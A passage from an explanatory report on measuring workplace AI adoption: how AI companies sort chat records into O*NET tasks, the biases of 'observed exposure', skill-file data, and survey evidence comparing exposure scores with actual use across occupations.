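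Total output rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among firms that had joined by June 2025. The total therefore grew by about six times its June 2025 level, and existing customers contributed nearly three of those six, so a count of adopting firms would miss about half of the growth.

Firms may have been doing less than seven times as much with AI, since newer models may write longer answers to the same request. Output began growing faster in early 2026 for all groups of customers, whenever they had joined. If this came from firms learning to use the product, the change should have come at different dates for early and late joiners. Chatterji and colleagues therefore attribute it to something that affected customers broadly, possibly including better models and growing interest in AI.

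In their comparison of US public companies, the median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. Adopters had also invested more per employee in intangibles, meaning assets such as research, software and ways of organising work. The researchers measured this investment as of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so adoption can't have caused it. The strongest link was with accumulated spending on sales, general and administrative costs, a rough stand-in for organisational know-how. That link halved and was no longer statistically significant when they left out technology and research-heavy industries. Companies that use a rival AI product instead count as non-adopters, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

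Large companies were more likely to adopt ChatGPT but used it less per employee. Within firms, use was spread across job types. Six months after adoption, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of weekly users at the average firm, and executives, founders and partners 9%. Early-career workers and trainees were only 7% of users but sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while senior staff sent fewer. The records don't include how many people in each group never use ChatGPT, so it's unclear which group is most likely to take it up.

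Use is becoming more frequent in the wider workforce too. Gallup found that the share of employees who use AI at least a few times a year rose from 45% in August 2025 (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) to 53% a year later. Daily use rose faster, from 10% to 16%, so daily users went from 22% to 30% of all users. Bick and colleagues found that the average user's weekly hours with generative AI have stayed flat since late 2024. These findings can both be true, because someone who replaces two long sessions a week with five short ones uses AI more often without spending more time on it. Hours will probably become a worse measure of intensity as agents spread, because a worker can spend a minute giving an instruction that keeps an agent busy for an hour.

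## What records of AI use show, and whom they leave out

AI companies have their customers' conversations, so they can study how people use AI without relying on what people remember. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published studies that sort samples of these conversations into O*NET's tasks, and economists increasingly use the results to measure which occupations AI affects. The studies cover far more cases than any survey, but each covers only one company's customers, and the conversations are usually sorted without information about the customer's job.

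### How a conversation becomes data

For its January 2026 report, Anthropic drew 1 million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and 1 million exchanges from its application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to Claude, according to the news site iAfrica. The Claude.ai sample mostly covers consumers, and the API sample mostly businesses. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft used 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Copilot.

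There are too many conversations for people to read, so software sorts them. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) explains that Anthropic's program turns each conversation and each O*NET task description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then files the conversation under the closest task. The three companies count different things, and they report very different patterns of use. The table uses the comparison by Bick and colleagues, who sorted all three sets of records into the same 332 O*NET activities.

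| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Microsoft (Copilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one record | A whole conversation | One message, with the ten before it as context | A whole conversation |
| Tasks per record | One | One | One or more, sharing the weight equally |
| Largest activity | Designing computer systems or applications, 16.7% | Editing written materials, 15.1% | Gathering information, 23.2% |
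| Share of the ten largest activities | 46.0% | 53.0% | 60.8% |

The choice of record matters because someone who asks for a report and then sends eleven corrections counts once under Anthropic's method and twelve times under OpenAI's.

Each O*NET task statement belongs to only one occupation, so matching a conversation to a task also assigns it to an occupation. If the program matches a conversation to a paralegal's task, the conversation counts as paralegal work, even if the user isn't a paralegal.

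The companies then add labels. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was, how much Claude decided for itself, whether the task succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal. Counting only work use can exclude most of the data. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, as National Review noted.

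Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input. This can be a single instruction ("translate this document") or a task followed by short corrections, such as asking for an edited email and then a more casual version. Conversations count as augmentation if people use Claude to learn something, develop a piece of work with it or get feedback on their own work. Anthropic found that augmentation made up just over half of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, while most API traffic was automation. Correcting a draft is hard to distinguish from developing it together, so small changes in these shares don't mean much.

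### Building observed exposure

The 33% figure for computer and mathematical occupations comes from these records. Two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined them with the 2023 feasibility ratings into a measure they call observed exposure. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Keep the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues' ratings mark as feasible, with or without extra software.
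2. Among those, count a task as covered only if it has enough work-related use in Claude's records from August and November 2025. Where two O*NET tasks have very similar wording, divide the conversations between them.
3. Give a covered task full weight if people automate it and half weight if they use Claude to augment their own work.
4. Average over all the occupation's tasks, weighting each by the share of working time it takes.

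An invented job shows how the steps work:

| Task (all figures invented) | Share of working time | Feasible | Enough use at work | Type of use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine emails | 40% | Yes | Yes | Automation | 40% |
| Drafting reports | 20% | Yes | Yes | Augmentation | 10% |
| Checking contracts | 15% | Yes | No | | 0% |
| Meeting clients | 25% | No | | | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 75% | 60% | | 50% |

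The gap between feasible work and observed exposure is 25 points in this job. Work that people don't use Claude for accounts for 15 of them. The other 10 come from the half weight for reports and would remain even if everyone in the job drafted every report with Claude. The half weight also affects the real figures. If people in computing used Claude for all of the 94% of work rated feasible, but always worked on it together with Claude, observed exposure would reach only 47%.

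Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives, whose main tasks increasingly turn up in API traffic. Data entry keyers, who copy information from documents into computers, are at 67%. Office and administrative work as a whole has a feasible share of 90%, close to that of computing. At the other end, 30% of workers are in occupations with a score of zero, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders. Most occupations are near the bottom: the median score is 0.00 and three-quarters score 0.10 or less, according to the summary figures in Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*

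A zero means the occupation's tasks appeared too rarely to pass the minimum, not that nobody in the occupation uses AI. For example, the records may miss a bartender who asks ChatGPT for a cocktail menu, or one who asks Claude in a conversation that the program classifies as marketing.

Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that each step involves a judgement, such as how much use is enough and how much more automation should count than augmentation. They tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of occupations hardly changed. This supports using the measure to compare occupations, but the levels it gives depend on choices such as counting augmentation at half weight.

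The levels can also conflict with newer estimates of what is feasible. Data entry keyers scored 89% for feasibility under the 2023 ratings. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) gives them 39% to 52%, depending on which of three open models did the rating. If those ratings are right, people already use Claude for more of the job than AI can speed up substantially. That seems unlikely, so either the new ratings are too low or some of the conversations counted as data entry belong to other occupations.

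### The link to official job projections

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the measure with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment forecasts for each occupation from 2024 to 2034. Forecast growth was 0.6 points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. The 2023 feasibility ratings alone had no such relationship with the forecasts, so the usage records seem to add information. The economists call this "some validation" and describe the link as slight.

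Agreement with the Bureau's forecasts is also weak validation because, as Massenkoff and McCrory note, its past forecasts improved little on simply extending earlier trends. Such agreement can show that the two measures pick out similar occupations, but it is little evidence that either has identified jobs AI will reduce. Massenkoff and McCrory found no clear rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations so far.

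Those occupations differ from the rest in many ways besides AI. Just before ChatGPT's release, workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than those with zero exposure, and 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of those with zero exposure. Rai's warning that exposure scores may pick up anything that affects office work therefore applies to observed exposure too.

### When the sorting goes wrong

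More than 15% of the ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's study fall under "Edit written materials or documents". Bick and colleagues found that only 2.4% of US workers are in occupations whose O*NET entries include that activity. Far more people than that edit things at work, but O*NET doesn't always list editing separately. For example, it counts a lawyer's editing of a contract as part of drafting legal documents. In Bick and colleagues' survey, which asks workers about tasks from their occupation's list, editing accounted for 0.1% of AI uses.

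Most O*NET tasks combine an activity with its purpose. A program that reads only the conversation can usually identify the activity, but it needs to know the person's occupation to identify the purpose. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks for help analysing data. The correct O*NET activity is "Research topics in area of expertise", but the program will probably choose "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. The program therefore assigns conversations from every sort of job to activities with general names.

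As a result, the sources' figures on what people use AI for match poorly. The table shows the correlations between their shares for the 332 activities, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker survey | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT | | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Claude | | | 0.08 |

These correlations make the records look somewhat worse than they are, because a few huge categories dominate the calculation. A single activity accounts for 50% to 64% of the squared disagreement between the survey and each company. Rank correlations, which compare only the order of the activities, are 0.62 to 0.69 among the three companies and 0.35 to 0.57 between the companies and the survey. When Bick and colleagues combine the activities into nine broad groups, ChatGPT and Claude also agree much better, with a correlation of 0.94. Copilot still doesn't match either,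 so fine distinctions between similar tasks can't explain its difference.

The survey is also imperfect, because it offers each worker only the ten most important tasks in their occupation and so misses AI use on the rest. Someone who fixes the grammar in a report might reasonably call that editing, as the program did. Bick and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to sort chat records by basic activities, such as writing, and leave out O*NET's purposes.

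The problem matters mainly when researchers then assign the conversations to occupations. Editing done by lawyers, nurses and salespeople raises the apparent AI use of the few occupations whose task lists include editing. Bick and colleagues conclude that occupation shares calculated this way are probably inaccurate, and they count Massenkoff and McCrory's study among those that rely on such shares.

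People also use AI for work outside their own occupation. OpenAI sorted more than 800,000 work-related messages from US ChatGPT users and found that almost 17% concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's. TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* reports that the share rises to over 40% when activities common to many jobs, such as writing and scheduling, are excluded. A marketing manager who uses ChatGPT to write a small program adds to the apparent use of AI by programmers.

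Even perfect sorting would not turn a task's share of conversations into its rate of adoption. In Bick and colleagues' framework,

conversations about a task = amount of the task in the economy × share of workers who use AI for it × conversations needed each time

Suppose 100 people debug software and 100 write product descriptions. Twenty of the debuggers use AI and need ten messages each, or 200 in total. Sixty of the writers use it and need two each, or 120 in total. Debugging accounts for 62.5% of the messages, although its adoption rate is a third of that for product descriptions. OpenAI's method is more prone to this distortion than the others because it counts individual messages.

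### Whose conversations they are

Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US jobs but account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business use, according to Yin and Ogut. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. These differences may arise both because AI is more useful in computing and because people who work in computing are more likely to choose Claude, whose coding tools are well known.

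Yin and Ogut write the measured exposure of an occupation as

measured exposure = (representation × true exposure) + task selection + noise

Representation is the occupation's share of the company's conversations divided by its share of employment. For computing on consumer Claude it is 32% ÷ 3.4%, or about 9.4, while for food preparation it is about 0.08. If two occupations have the same true exposure but one has twice the representation, its measured exposure will be about twice as high. Task selection accounts for the possibility that workers who use the product do different tasks with it from others in the same occupation. Collecting more conversations from the same customers reduces the noise but not the other errors.

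To find out how much this matters, Yin and Ogut estimated the relationship between exposure and employment ten times, using the same method and the same US census survey data for 2015 to 2024. They compared how employment changed after 2022 in more and less exposed occupations, and varied only the usage measure, drawing on different rounds of Claude data and on Copilot. In all ten versions, employment fell where exposure was higher, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. Within Claude's consumer data alone, the estimated fall for an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average was 0.12 percentage points using the earliest round and 0.22 points using the latest, about fourteen months later. Over that time, 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut think this was partly because new products such as the coding agent Claude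 Code brought in different users.

A separate comparison used the observed exposure formula with Claude's consumer records and then with its business records. In all three rounds that had both, the estimates showed a fall in employment with consumer records and a rise with business records. None of the estimates from business records was statistically significant, so they are compatible with no effect.

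None of the ten estimates is strong evidence about AI's effect on jobs. For six of them, employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging before 2022, so the method can't separate AI's effect from whatever caused that divergence. But the finding that the choice of records changes the answer holds up. When Yin and Ogut left out the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, the largest estimate was still 1.8 times the smallest.

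They then tried to remove the effect of who uses the product by dividing each occupation's measured exposure by its representation:

| Estimated change for one standard deviation more exposure | Original | Reweighted to the workforce | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, observed exposure | −0.139 points | −0.010 points | 93% |
| Employment, Copilot | −0.191 points | −0.110 points | 42% |
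| Projected job growth 2024–34, observed exposure | −0.70 points | −0.38 points | 45% |

After reweighting, the estimated employment effect of observed exposure is no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate based on Copilot data changes less. Copilot's users are more like the general workforce, so this is what one would expect if representation is the cause of these changes.

The correction probably removes too much. It treats every excess of conversations over employment as a distortion, although some of the excess exists because AI is more useful to programmers than to cooks. Yin and Ogut point out that workers in over-represented occupations also report more AI use in Bick and colleagues' survey. If a measure consists only of conversation shares, dividing by representation leaves only the occupation's share of employment. The reweighted ranking is topped by very large occupations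 (customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers), while the original was topped by statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range, assuming that task selection biases the results in the same direction as representation does.

The link to the official job projections is the more fragile result. When Yin and Ogut replaced observed exposure with Copilot's measure, a one-standard-deviation increase was associated with projected growth 1.50 points lower. With ChatGPT's records, it was associated with growth 1.74 points higher, and with workers' own reports of AI use, 1.67 points higher. These are different kinds of measure, so they needn't agree exactly, but someone who started from the workers' reports would conclude that the government expects faster growth in the occupations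 that use AI most.

Combining companies' records can help correct for differences in their users, but companies publish different amounts of detail. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* averages Claude and ChatGPT records for each occupation. Scores based on Claude alone run from 5% to 62%, while the combined scores run only from 15.8% to 29.8%. Part of that narrowing may come from correcting for the many programmers who use Claude. But the ChatGPT figures are public only for 41 broad activities, compared with more than 17,000 tasks for Claude, and averaging over broad groups makes occupations look more alike. Google's study of Gemini use has no public task-level data, so Bick and colleagues had to leave it out.

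The records leave out some kinds of workers more than others. Weighting occupations by their presence in Claude's consumer conversations produces a workforce that is better paid and better educated than the real one, with fewer people from occupations where disability is common. When Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund, a ranking based on Claude's users sent 39% of the money to occupations that a ranking based on the whole workforce did not identify as exposed to AI. Many of the occupations the records hardly cover are in personal care, food preparation and building maintenance, where a low score could mean that AI is of little use or just that few workers have tried it.

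### What the records are still good for

Most of these problems affect comparisons between occupations. They matter less for studying what a company's active users do, how they work with AI, or how that changes from week to week. Anthropic's earlier reports used seven-day samples, but it now samples conversations continuously and can track use by the hour. The share of conversations that are personal rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. No survey could collect this detail cheaply. Changes over longer periods are harder to interpret because the customers change as well as their habits.

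The records can also contribute to estimates of productivity if researchers combine them with other data. Bick and colleagues show that, provided every task needs about the same number of conversations,

gain in output = share of all work done with AI × average gain on that work

Conversation shares help estimate the average gain on AI-assisted work, because they indicate which tasks to weight most heavily. In a hypothetical economy where AI assists 15% of work and raises output on that work by 25%, the overall gain is 3.75%. A figure like the 15% has to come from a survey, because the shares in the companies' records would not change if twice as many workers used AI for the same mix of tasks.

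### Agents leave a different trace

Records of conversations suited a time when people mostly chatted with AI. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared Claude Code, where an agent works on files and programs by itself, with its chat product and Cowork, which handles longer office jobs. It rated Claude's autonomy, meaning how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 to 5. The rating was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more when asking for the same type of output, and the rest came from differences in what they asked for.

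Requests for blog posts and articles, for example, are much alike in Claude Code and in chat or Cowork. But the median conversation that produces one in chat or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single instruction from the user. People tend to run stronger models in Claude Code, but even among sessions that used Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet model, autonomy was 0.26 points higher there, so the product itself seems to change how people work.

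Agents make AI use harder to count. OpenAI's method would count the post written in chat thirteen times and the one written by an agent once, although the agent did more of the work. Counting whole conversations avoids this problem, but it assigns each agent session to a single task, even though a session may run for hours and cover several. Observed exposure gives automation twice the weight of augmentation, so it would rise if people moved the same tasks from chat to agents. Massenkoff and McCrory chose this weighting because they want to measure the risk to jobs, but it means the score can rise without any new use of AI. Anthropic expects classification to become even harder as AI systems interact more with each other.

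People who use agents for recurring work often write skill files, which contain a short description of the job and the steps the agent should follow. Many publish theirs on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Lee and colleagues argue that a skill file is better evidence of delegation than a chat, because it takes effort to write, while a question may be idle curiosity. They started with 3.8 million files collected in July 2026 and removed those that were unreadable, too short, not in English, unrelated to work or duplicates, which left about 888,000. They then compared the description in each file with nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks and scored each task by its average similarity to all the files. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the importance of each task.

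Computer programmers scored highest, followed by software testers and management analysts, and oral surgeons scored lowest. The scores correlate at only 0.26 with observed exposure, but at 0.47 with the 2023 feasibility ratings and 0.56 with a measure of what AI could learn by trial and error. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that people build agents for work the technology can do reliably, but will chat with AI about anything. Scores rise with pay among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less, but fall with pay among those that need a master's or more. Well-paid professionals may have work that is hard to write down as instructions, or they may prefer not to write it down. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

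Some of these results could arise without any delegation, because the method scores each task by its average similarity to every file. A task can therefore score well if its wording resembles office and software documents in general, even if no file describes it. That would favour occupations with a lot of information work, much as the feasibility ratings do, and would produce the closer match with those ratings. Counting the tasks that have at least a few closely matching files would be a more direct test.

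Lee and colleagues got similar results from about 53,000 skills on a separate marketplace run by Manus, an AI agent company, so the pattern doesn't depend on GitHub alone. But publishing a skill is different from using it, and the people who publish them are mostly technical early adopters, so programmers are over-represented here too, perhaps even more than among Claude's users. The main advantage of this data is that anyone can collect the files again next year without asking an AI company.

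## Where exposure scores and actual use disagree

AI companies' records cover only people who use AI, so they can't show what share of an occupation's workers use it. Surveys can, and Bick and colleagues designed theirs to match O*NET's tasks, so exposure scores can be checked against actual use. The scores predict fairly well which occupations use AI more, but they are badly wrong for some kinds of work, especially clerical jobs, and they are poor predictors of which individuals use it.

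### Asking workers about ten tasks

O*NET lists 2,040 detailed work activities, too many to put in a questionnaire. The survey therefore first asks for the worker's job title, and software matches it to an occupation. Each worker then sees the ten activities that O*NET rates as most important for that occupation, ticks the ones they do, and says which of those they regularly do with generative AI. The 13,920 workers in the four rounds ticked 4.7 activities on average.

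The answers give two adoption rates: the share of an occupation's workers who use AI for their job, and the share of people doing a task who use AI for it. The rankings were fairly stable. Occupation rates in November 2025 correlated at 0.80 to 0.84 with those in the other rounds, and task rates at 0.73 to 0.76.

Respondents are paid members of a commercial online panel. The team weighted the answers to match official data on age, education, occupation and other characteristics, but roofers who fill in online surveys may still be more comfortable with software than other roofers. Some occupation rates are also based on as few as 20 people, and with a sample that small, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points.

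### How much of the variation the scores explain

The table shows how much of the variation in adoption rates across occupations each score accounts for. A score at 100% would predict every occupation's adoption rate exactly.

| Exposure score | Differences between occupations explained | Differences between tasks explained |
|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | 53% | no task scores |
| Eloundou and colleagues, zeta (imagined software counts fully) | 50% | 44% |
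| Eloundou and colleagues, beta (counts half) | 40% | 34% |
| Webb | 23% | no task scores |
| Eloundou and colleagues, alpha (chatbot alone) | 5% | 7% |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 0.6% | no task scores |

Bick and colleagues summarise the results as 5% to 53% across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks, a summary that omits the 0.6% figure. Alpha predicts use poorly even though it counts only what a plain chatbot could do. Zeta also counts what additional software could do. Raters had to imagine much of that software in 2023, but workers could buy much of it by 2025, so it makes sense that zeta predicts use better.

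The Felten score does best even though it doesn't rate individual tasks, which fits Rai's finding that it mostly reflects how much thinking a job involves. Much of the accuracy of all these scores may come from separating office workers, who use AI more, from manual workers, and that doesn't help anyone compare two office jobs. The scores did far worse in Germany, where Lindenlaub and colleagues found that exposure alone accounted for 14% of the differences in AI use between occupations. Their survey dates from 2024, so German workers had had less time to adopt the tools.

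Predicting whether an individual worker uses AI at work is harder. Occupation accounts for only 17.6% of the variation, and zeta accounts for 8.1%, less than half of that.

### Scoring four stages of AI

Some of these errors might come from the age of the best-known ratings, which date from 2023. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) introduces a score that changes as AI advances through four stages: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) and agents.

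They split O*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and gave each a share of the task's time. Preparing a tax return, for instance, includes gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income and authorising the return. Three language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask at every stage on three questions. How much of the time could AI save? Could AI finish the subtask to a professional standard without a person? Does a person keep an advantage, because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or judgement that is hard to put into words? The task's score is

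exposure = (time saved + share AI could complete alone + (100 − share where people keep an advantage)) ÷ 3

If AI could save 60% of the time on a task and complete 40% of it alone, and people kept an advantage on 30%, the score would be (60 + 40 + 70) ÷ 3, or about 57. For the first two questions, the models gave one answer based on capability alone and another that allowed for cost, regulation and how organisations work. The more cautious answer counted, so the score includes some of the obstacles that the 2023 ratings left out.

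Dominski and colleagues compared the scores with adoption rates from Bick and colleagues' survey for the 141 occupations that both cover. Adoption in these occupations averaged 45% and ranged from 5% to 87%.

| Stage | Common at work from | Average exposure score | Correlation of score with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | before 2023 | 12 | −0.01 |
| Chatbots | March 2023 | 27 | 0.40 |
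| Reasoning models | January 2025 | 36 | 0.57 |
| Agents | January 2026 | 45 | 0.57 |

The average score of 45 matches the average adoption rate of 45% only by coincidence, because the score is an index out of 100, not a forecast of use.

The change in an occupation's score predicts use better than the score's level. The rise from the first stage to the agent stage correlates with use at 0.71, the rise from the first stage to reasoning models at 0.74, and the step from chatbots to reasoning models at 0.77. This is mostly because the level at the agent stage includes the starting score. The starting score reflects older machine learning, which needed specialists and spread to few workplaces, and it is unrelated to who uses generative AI. Subtracting it removes that irrelevant variation and leaves what chatbots, reasoning models and agents added. Dominski and colleagues also point out that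 the level reflects lasting features of a job, such as how digital and analytical it is, which are associated with education and pay.

The step to reasoning models may do best partly because of when the surveys were run. Two of the four rounds took place before agents became common at work, and the other two soon after.

However, the improvement over the old ratings is small. Zeta, from 2023, correlates with use at 0.73 in the same occupations, about the same as the longer changes. The newer score's advantage may also come partly from its raters, which are much newer than GPT-4 and have probably learned from text about who uses AI. Exposure also still predicts use poorly in some occupations. Programmers' exposure rose by 65 points and 81% of them use AI, but web developers' exposure rose by 56 points and only 43% do. Among dining room attendants, bartenders' helpers and similar workers, exposure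 rose by just 9 points, yet 35% use AI.

### Clerical jobs use less AI than predicted

To find the occupations where AI adoption differed most from what zeta scores predict, Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores and adoption rates and compared each occupation with it. The line gives the typical adoption rate for occupations with a given score. The highest rate it predicts appears to be about 61%, so it under-predicts adoption in any occupation with a higher rate.

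AI use falls furthest below predicted levels in clerical and administrative jobs, and receptionists have the largest gap. Among medical secretaries, 16.8% use AI, compared with a predicted 61%. The figures are 18.1% and 51.8% for bank tellers, and 34.4% and 61% for insurance claims clerks. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may lack technical skills or have little incentive to use AI, and that fixed procedures, compliance rules and confidential data may also limit their use of it.

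The task results support the idea that rules and privacy limit AI use, at least in medicine. Only 4.9% of people who prescribe treatments use AI to do it, compared with a predicted 25.5%, and only 14.6% of those who prepare health documents do, compared with 27.8%. But confidential data doesn't always keep people from using AI: 79.7% of personal financial advisers and 85.4% of information security analysts use it. An adviser can often choose a tool and leave out the client's name, while a medical secretary works in the hospital's records system, where someone else decides which software can access the files.

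For some tasks the rating looks wrong. The most over-predicted task is operating communications equipment, with predicted use of 27.5% and actual use of 3.6%. Operating office equipment is also over-predicted. Neither has an obvious privacy problem, but a receptionist transferring a call has little use for a chatbot. Data entry keyers, with predicted use of 56.1% and actual use of 26.7%, may be another case, because *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* gives them much lower exposure than the 2023 ratings do. A lower score would lower the prediction and close part of the gap.

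The survey can also miss automation in these jobs, because only people who still do a task report whether they use AI for it. If a company's AI system answers half the customers directly, the representatives who handle the rest can truthfully say that they don't use AI. Only 30.1% of customer service representatives report using it, against a predicted 61%, while their main tasks appear increasingly often in the traffic that businesses send to Claude. Low adoption among workers can therefore coexist with a lot of automation.

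### Jobs that use more AI than predicted

Other occupations use AI more than their exposure scores predict, including chief executives (79.7% against a predicted 52.4%), network and computer systems administrators (82.4% against 56.6%) and special education teachers (70.9% against 38.6%). Bick and colleagues think the common factor is autonomy. In a summary for the St. Louis Fed, they write that workers with latitude over how they do their work often find uses that the scores missed. A special education teacher, for example, spends the day with children but also writes lesson plans, and decides how to write them. Repairers of computers and office machines (75.7% against 36%) have mostly physical tasks, but they presumably use AI to look up faults.

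Autonomy is a less convincing explanation for construction equipment operators (60.7% against 19.5%), shuttle drivers (55.9% against 30.1%) and laundry workers (49% against 20.6%). These rates could be partly due to chance in the sample. The ten largest gaps among about 140 occupations will include some that chance made larger, most likely in small occupations. Some workers may also have been assigned to the wrong occupation, because about 60% didn't choose a job title suggested as they typed and instead went through a matching program that proposed occupations. If a construction company's office manager were counted as an equipment operator, that would raise the operators' rate.

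### Testing skills and incentives

Some workers may use less AI because they have never learned how to use it well. In one of three tests of this idea, Bick and colleagues looked at people who use AI for at least one task. Those who were already using it six months earlier use it for 0.43 more tasks than those who were not, a difference of about 9% of the average worker's task list. But early users may simply be more enthusiastic about AI, which could also explain the difference.

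To reduce the influence of personal enthusiasm, the team predicted each person's AI use on their other tasks from how often other people use AI for those tasks. Suppose one marketing worker's job includes data analysis, where AI use is common, and another's includes setting up event venues, where it is rare. If the first also uses AI more for writing emails, her own enthusiasm is a less likely reason, because the prediction is based on other people's use. By this method, when AI use on a worker's other tasks was 10 points higher, use on the remaining task was 5.4 to 7.0 points higher. The same approach suggested that people whose tasks lead them to use AI at work are also more likely to use it at home.

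This is decent evidence that experience carries over, but it depends on keen AI users not seeking out jobs full of AI-friendly tasks. The researchers could control only for broad occupation groups, because tasks vary too little within narrow occupations to allow a comparison.

Employers can supply skills as well as permission. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They worked in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as office clerks, accountants and software developers. Where the employer offered no encouragement, tools or training, about 40% had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where it offered all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Some of that difference must arise because employers invest where AI is most useful or where staff already like it. But differences in the work alone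 seem unlikely to explain a 53-point gap within a group of highly exposed occupations.

The evidence on incentives is weaker. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official pay records and found that chatbot users earned no more than similar non-users two years after ChatGPT's launch. Their estimates rule out an average effect above 2%, and the result held for daily users and in all 11 occupations. Most users didn't get more free time either, as 85% said they spent the time saved on other tasks. Workers who didn't like the technology therefore had little to gain from learning it. But pay can't explain why some of these occupations use AI more than others, because users earned no more in any of them. If incentives do differ between jobs, the difference probably comes from something else, such as getting rid of tedious work or keeping up with colleagues.

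### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". The share of workers who use AI is above 20% in over 80% of occupations, but above 50% in only about 40%. The drop is proportionally larger for individual tasks, with adoption rates above 20% in more than 40% of tasks and above 50% in fewer than 3%.

An occupation's AI adoption rate can be much higher than the rate for any one of its tasks, because workers use AI for different tasks. 87.3% of computer and information research scientists use AI, but the highest rate for any task in the economy is 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Suppose a job has five tasks and 30% of workers use AI for each. If their choices on different tasks were unrelated, 83% of workers would use AI for at least one task (1 − 0.7⁵). If the same workers used it for all five, only 30% would use it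 at all. Real jobs fall between these two cases, so two occupations with similar use on each task can have quite different adoption rates.

Exposure scores can do reasonably well for occupations and badly for people because they give every worker in an occupation the same number, while within most occupations some workers use AI and others don't. As noted earlier, the task explains 11% of the variation in use, and the task and the worker together explain 44%, which means that some people use AI across most of their work. Age, education, sex and race barely help to identify these people, since adding all four to the task raises the share explained only from 11.2% to 12.7%. Experience, beliefs and the employer are likelier causes. An employer who wants more use might therefore achieve more by helping the staff who don't use AI than by looking for more exposed tasks.

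### Exposure counts for more in some workplaces

European data give a closer look at workplaces and don't rely on an online panel. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey, for which interviewers met about 36,600 workers in 35 countries face to face, mostly in the first half of 2024. They asked about AI that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations, with ChatGPT among the examples.

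At that time 12% used AI at work. That figure is out of date, although Eurostat's 2025 data imply that only about 15% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI for work (32.7% had used it in the past three months, and 46.1% of those had used it for work). The differences between more and less exposed jobs are more informative. In the least exposed fifth of jobs, 1.5% of workers used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Exposure mattered a great deal, but about three-quarters of the most exposed workers still didn't use AI. Adoption was 10.1 percentage points higher in occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed, but the difference fell to 4.9 points when Henseke compared workers with similar education, computer use, industries and workplaces.

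Henseke found that exposure made more difference to AI use among people with higher education, those whose work involves problem-solving and difficult decisions, and those whose employers consult them and let them influence decisions. These three differences remained when he considered all the factors together. Control over the order, method and speed of one's own work mattered only when he considered it alone, since workers who have it also tend to have the other advantages. The same was true of training and workplace size. This partly supports Bick and colleagues' autonomy explanation. Having a say in how the organisation works seems to matter more than freedom over one's own tasks, though Henseke's data can't show that giving employees more say would raise use.

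AI adoption ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. In Romania and Portugal, even workers in highly exposed jobs rarely used AI. The link between exposure and use was strongest in countries where many people work at a computer nearly all the time (a correlation of 0.88). Among countries with similar computer use, the link was stronger where workplace training was common and where jobs involved more problem-solving. National productivity did not help explain the differences. With only 35 countries, these are rough associations.

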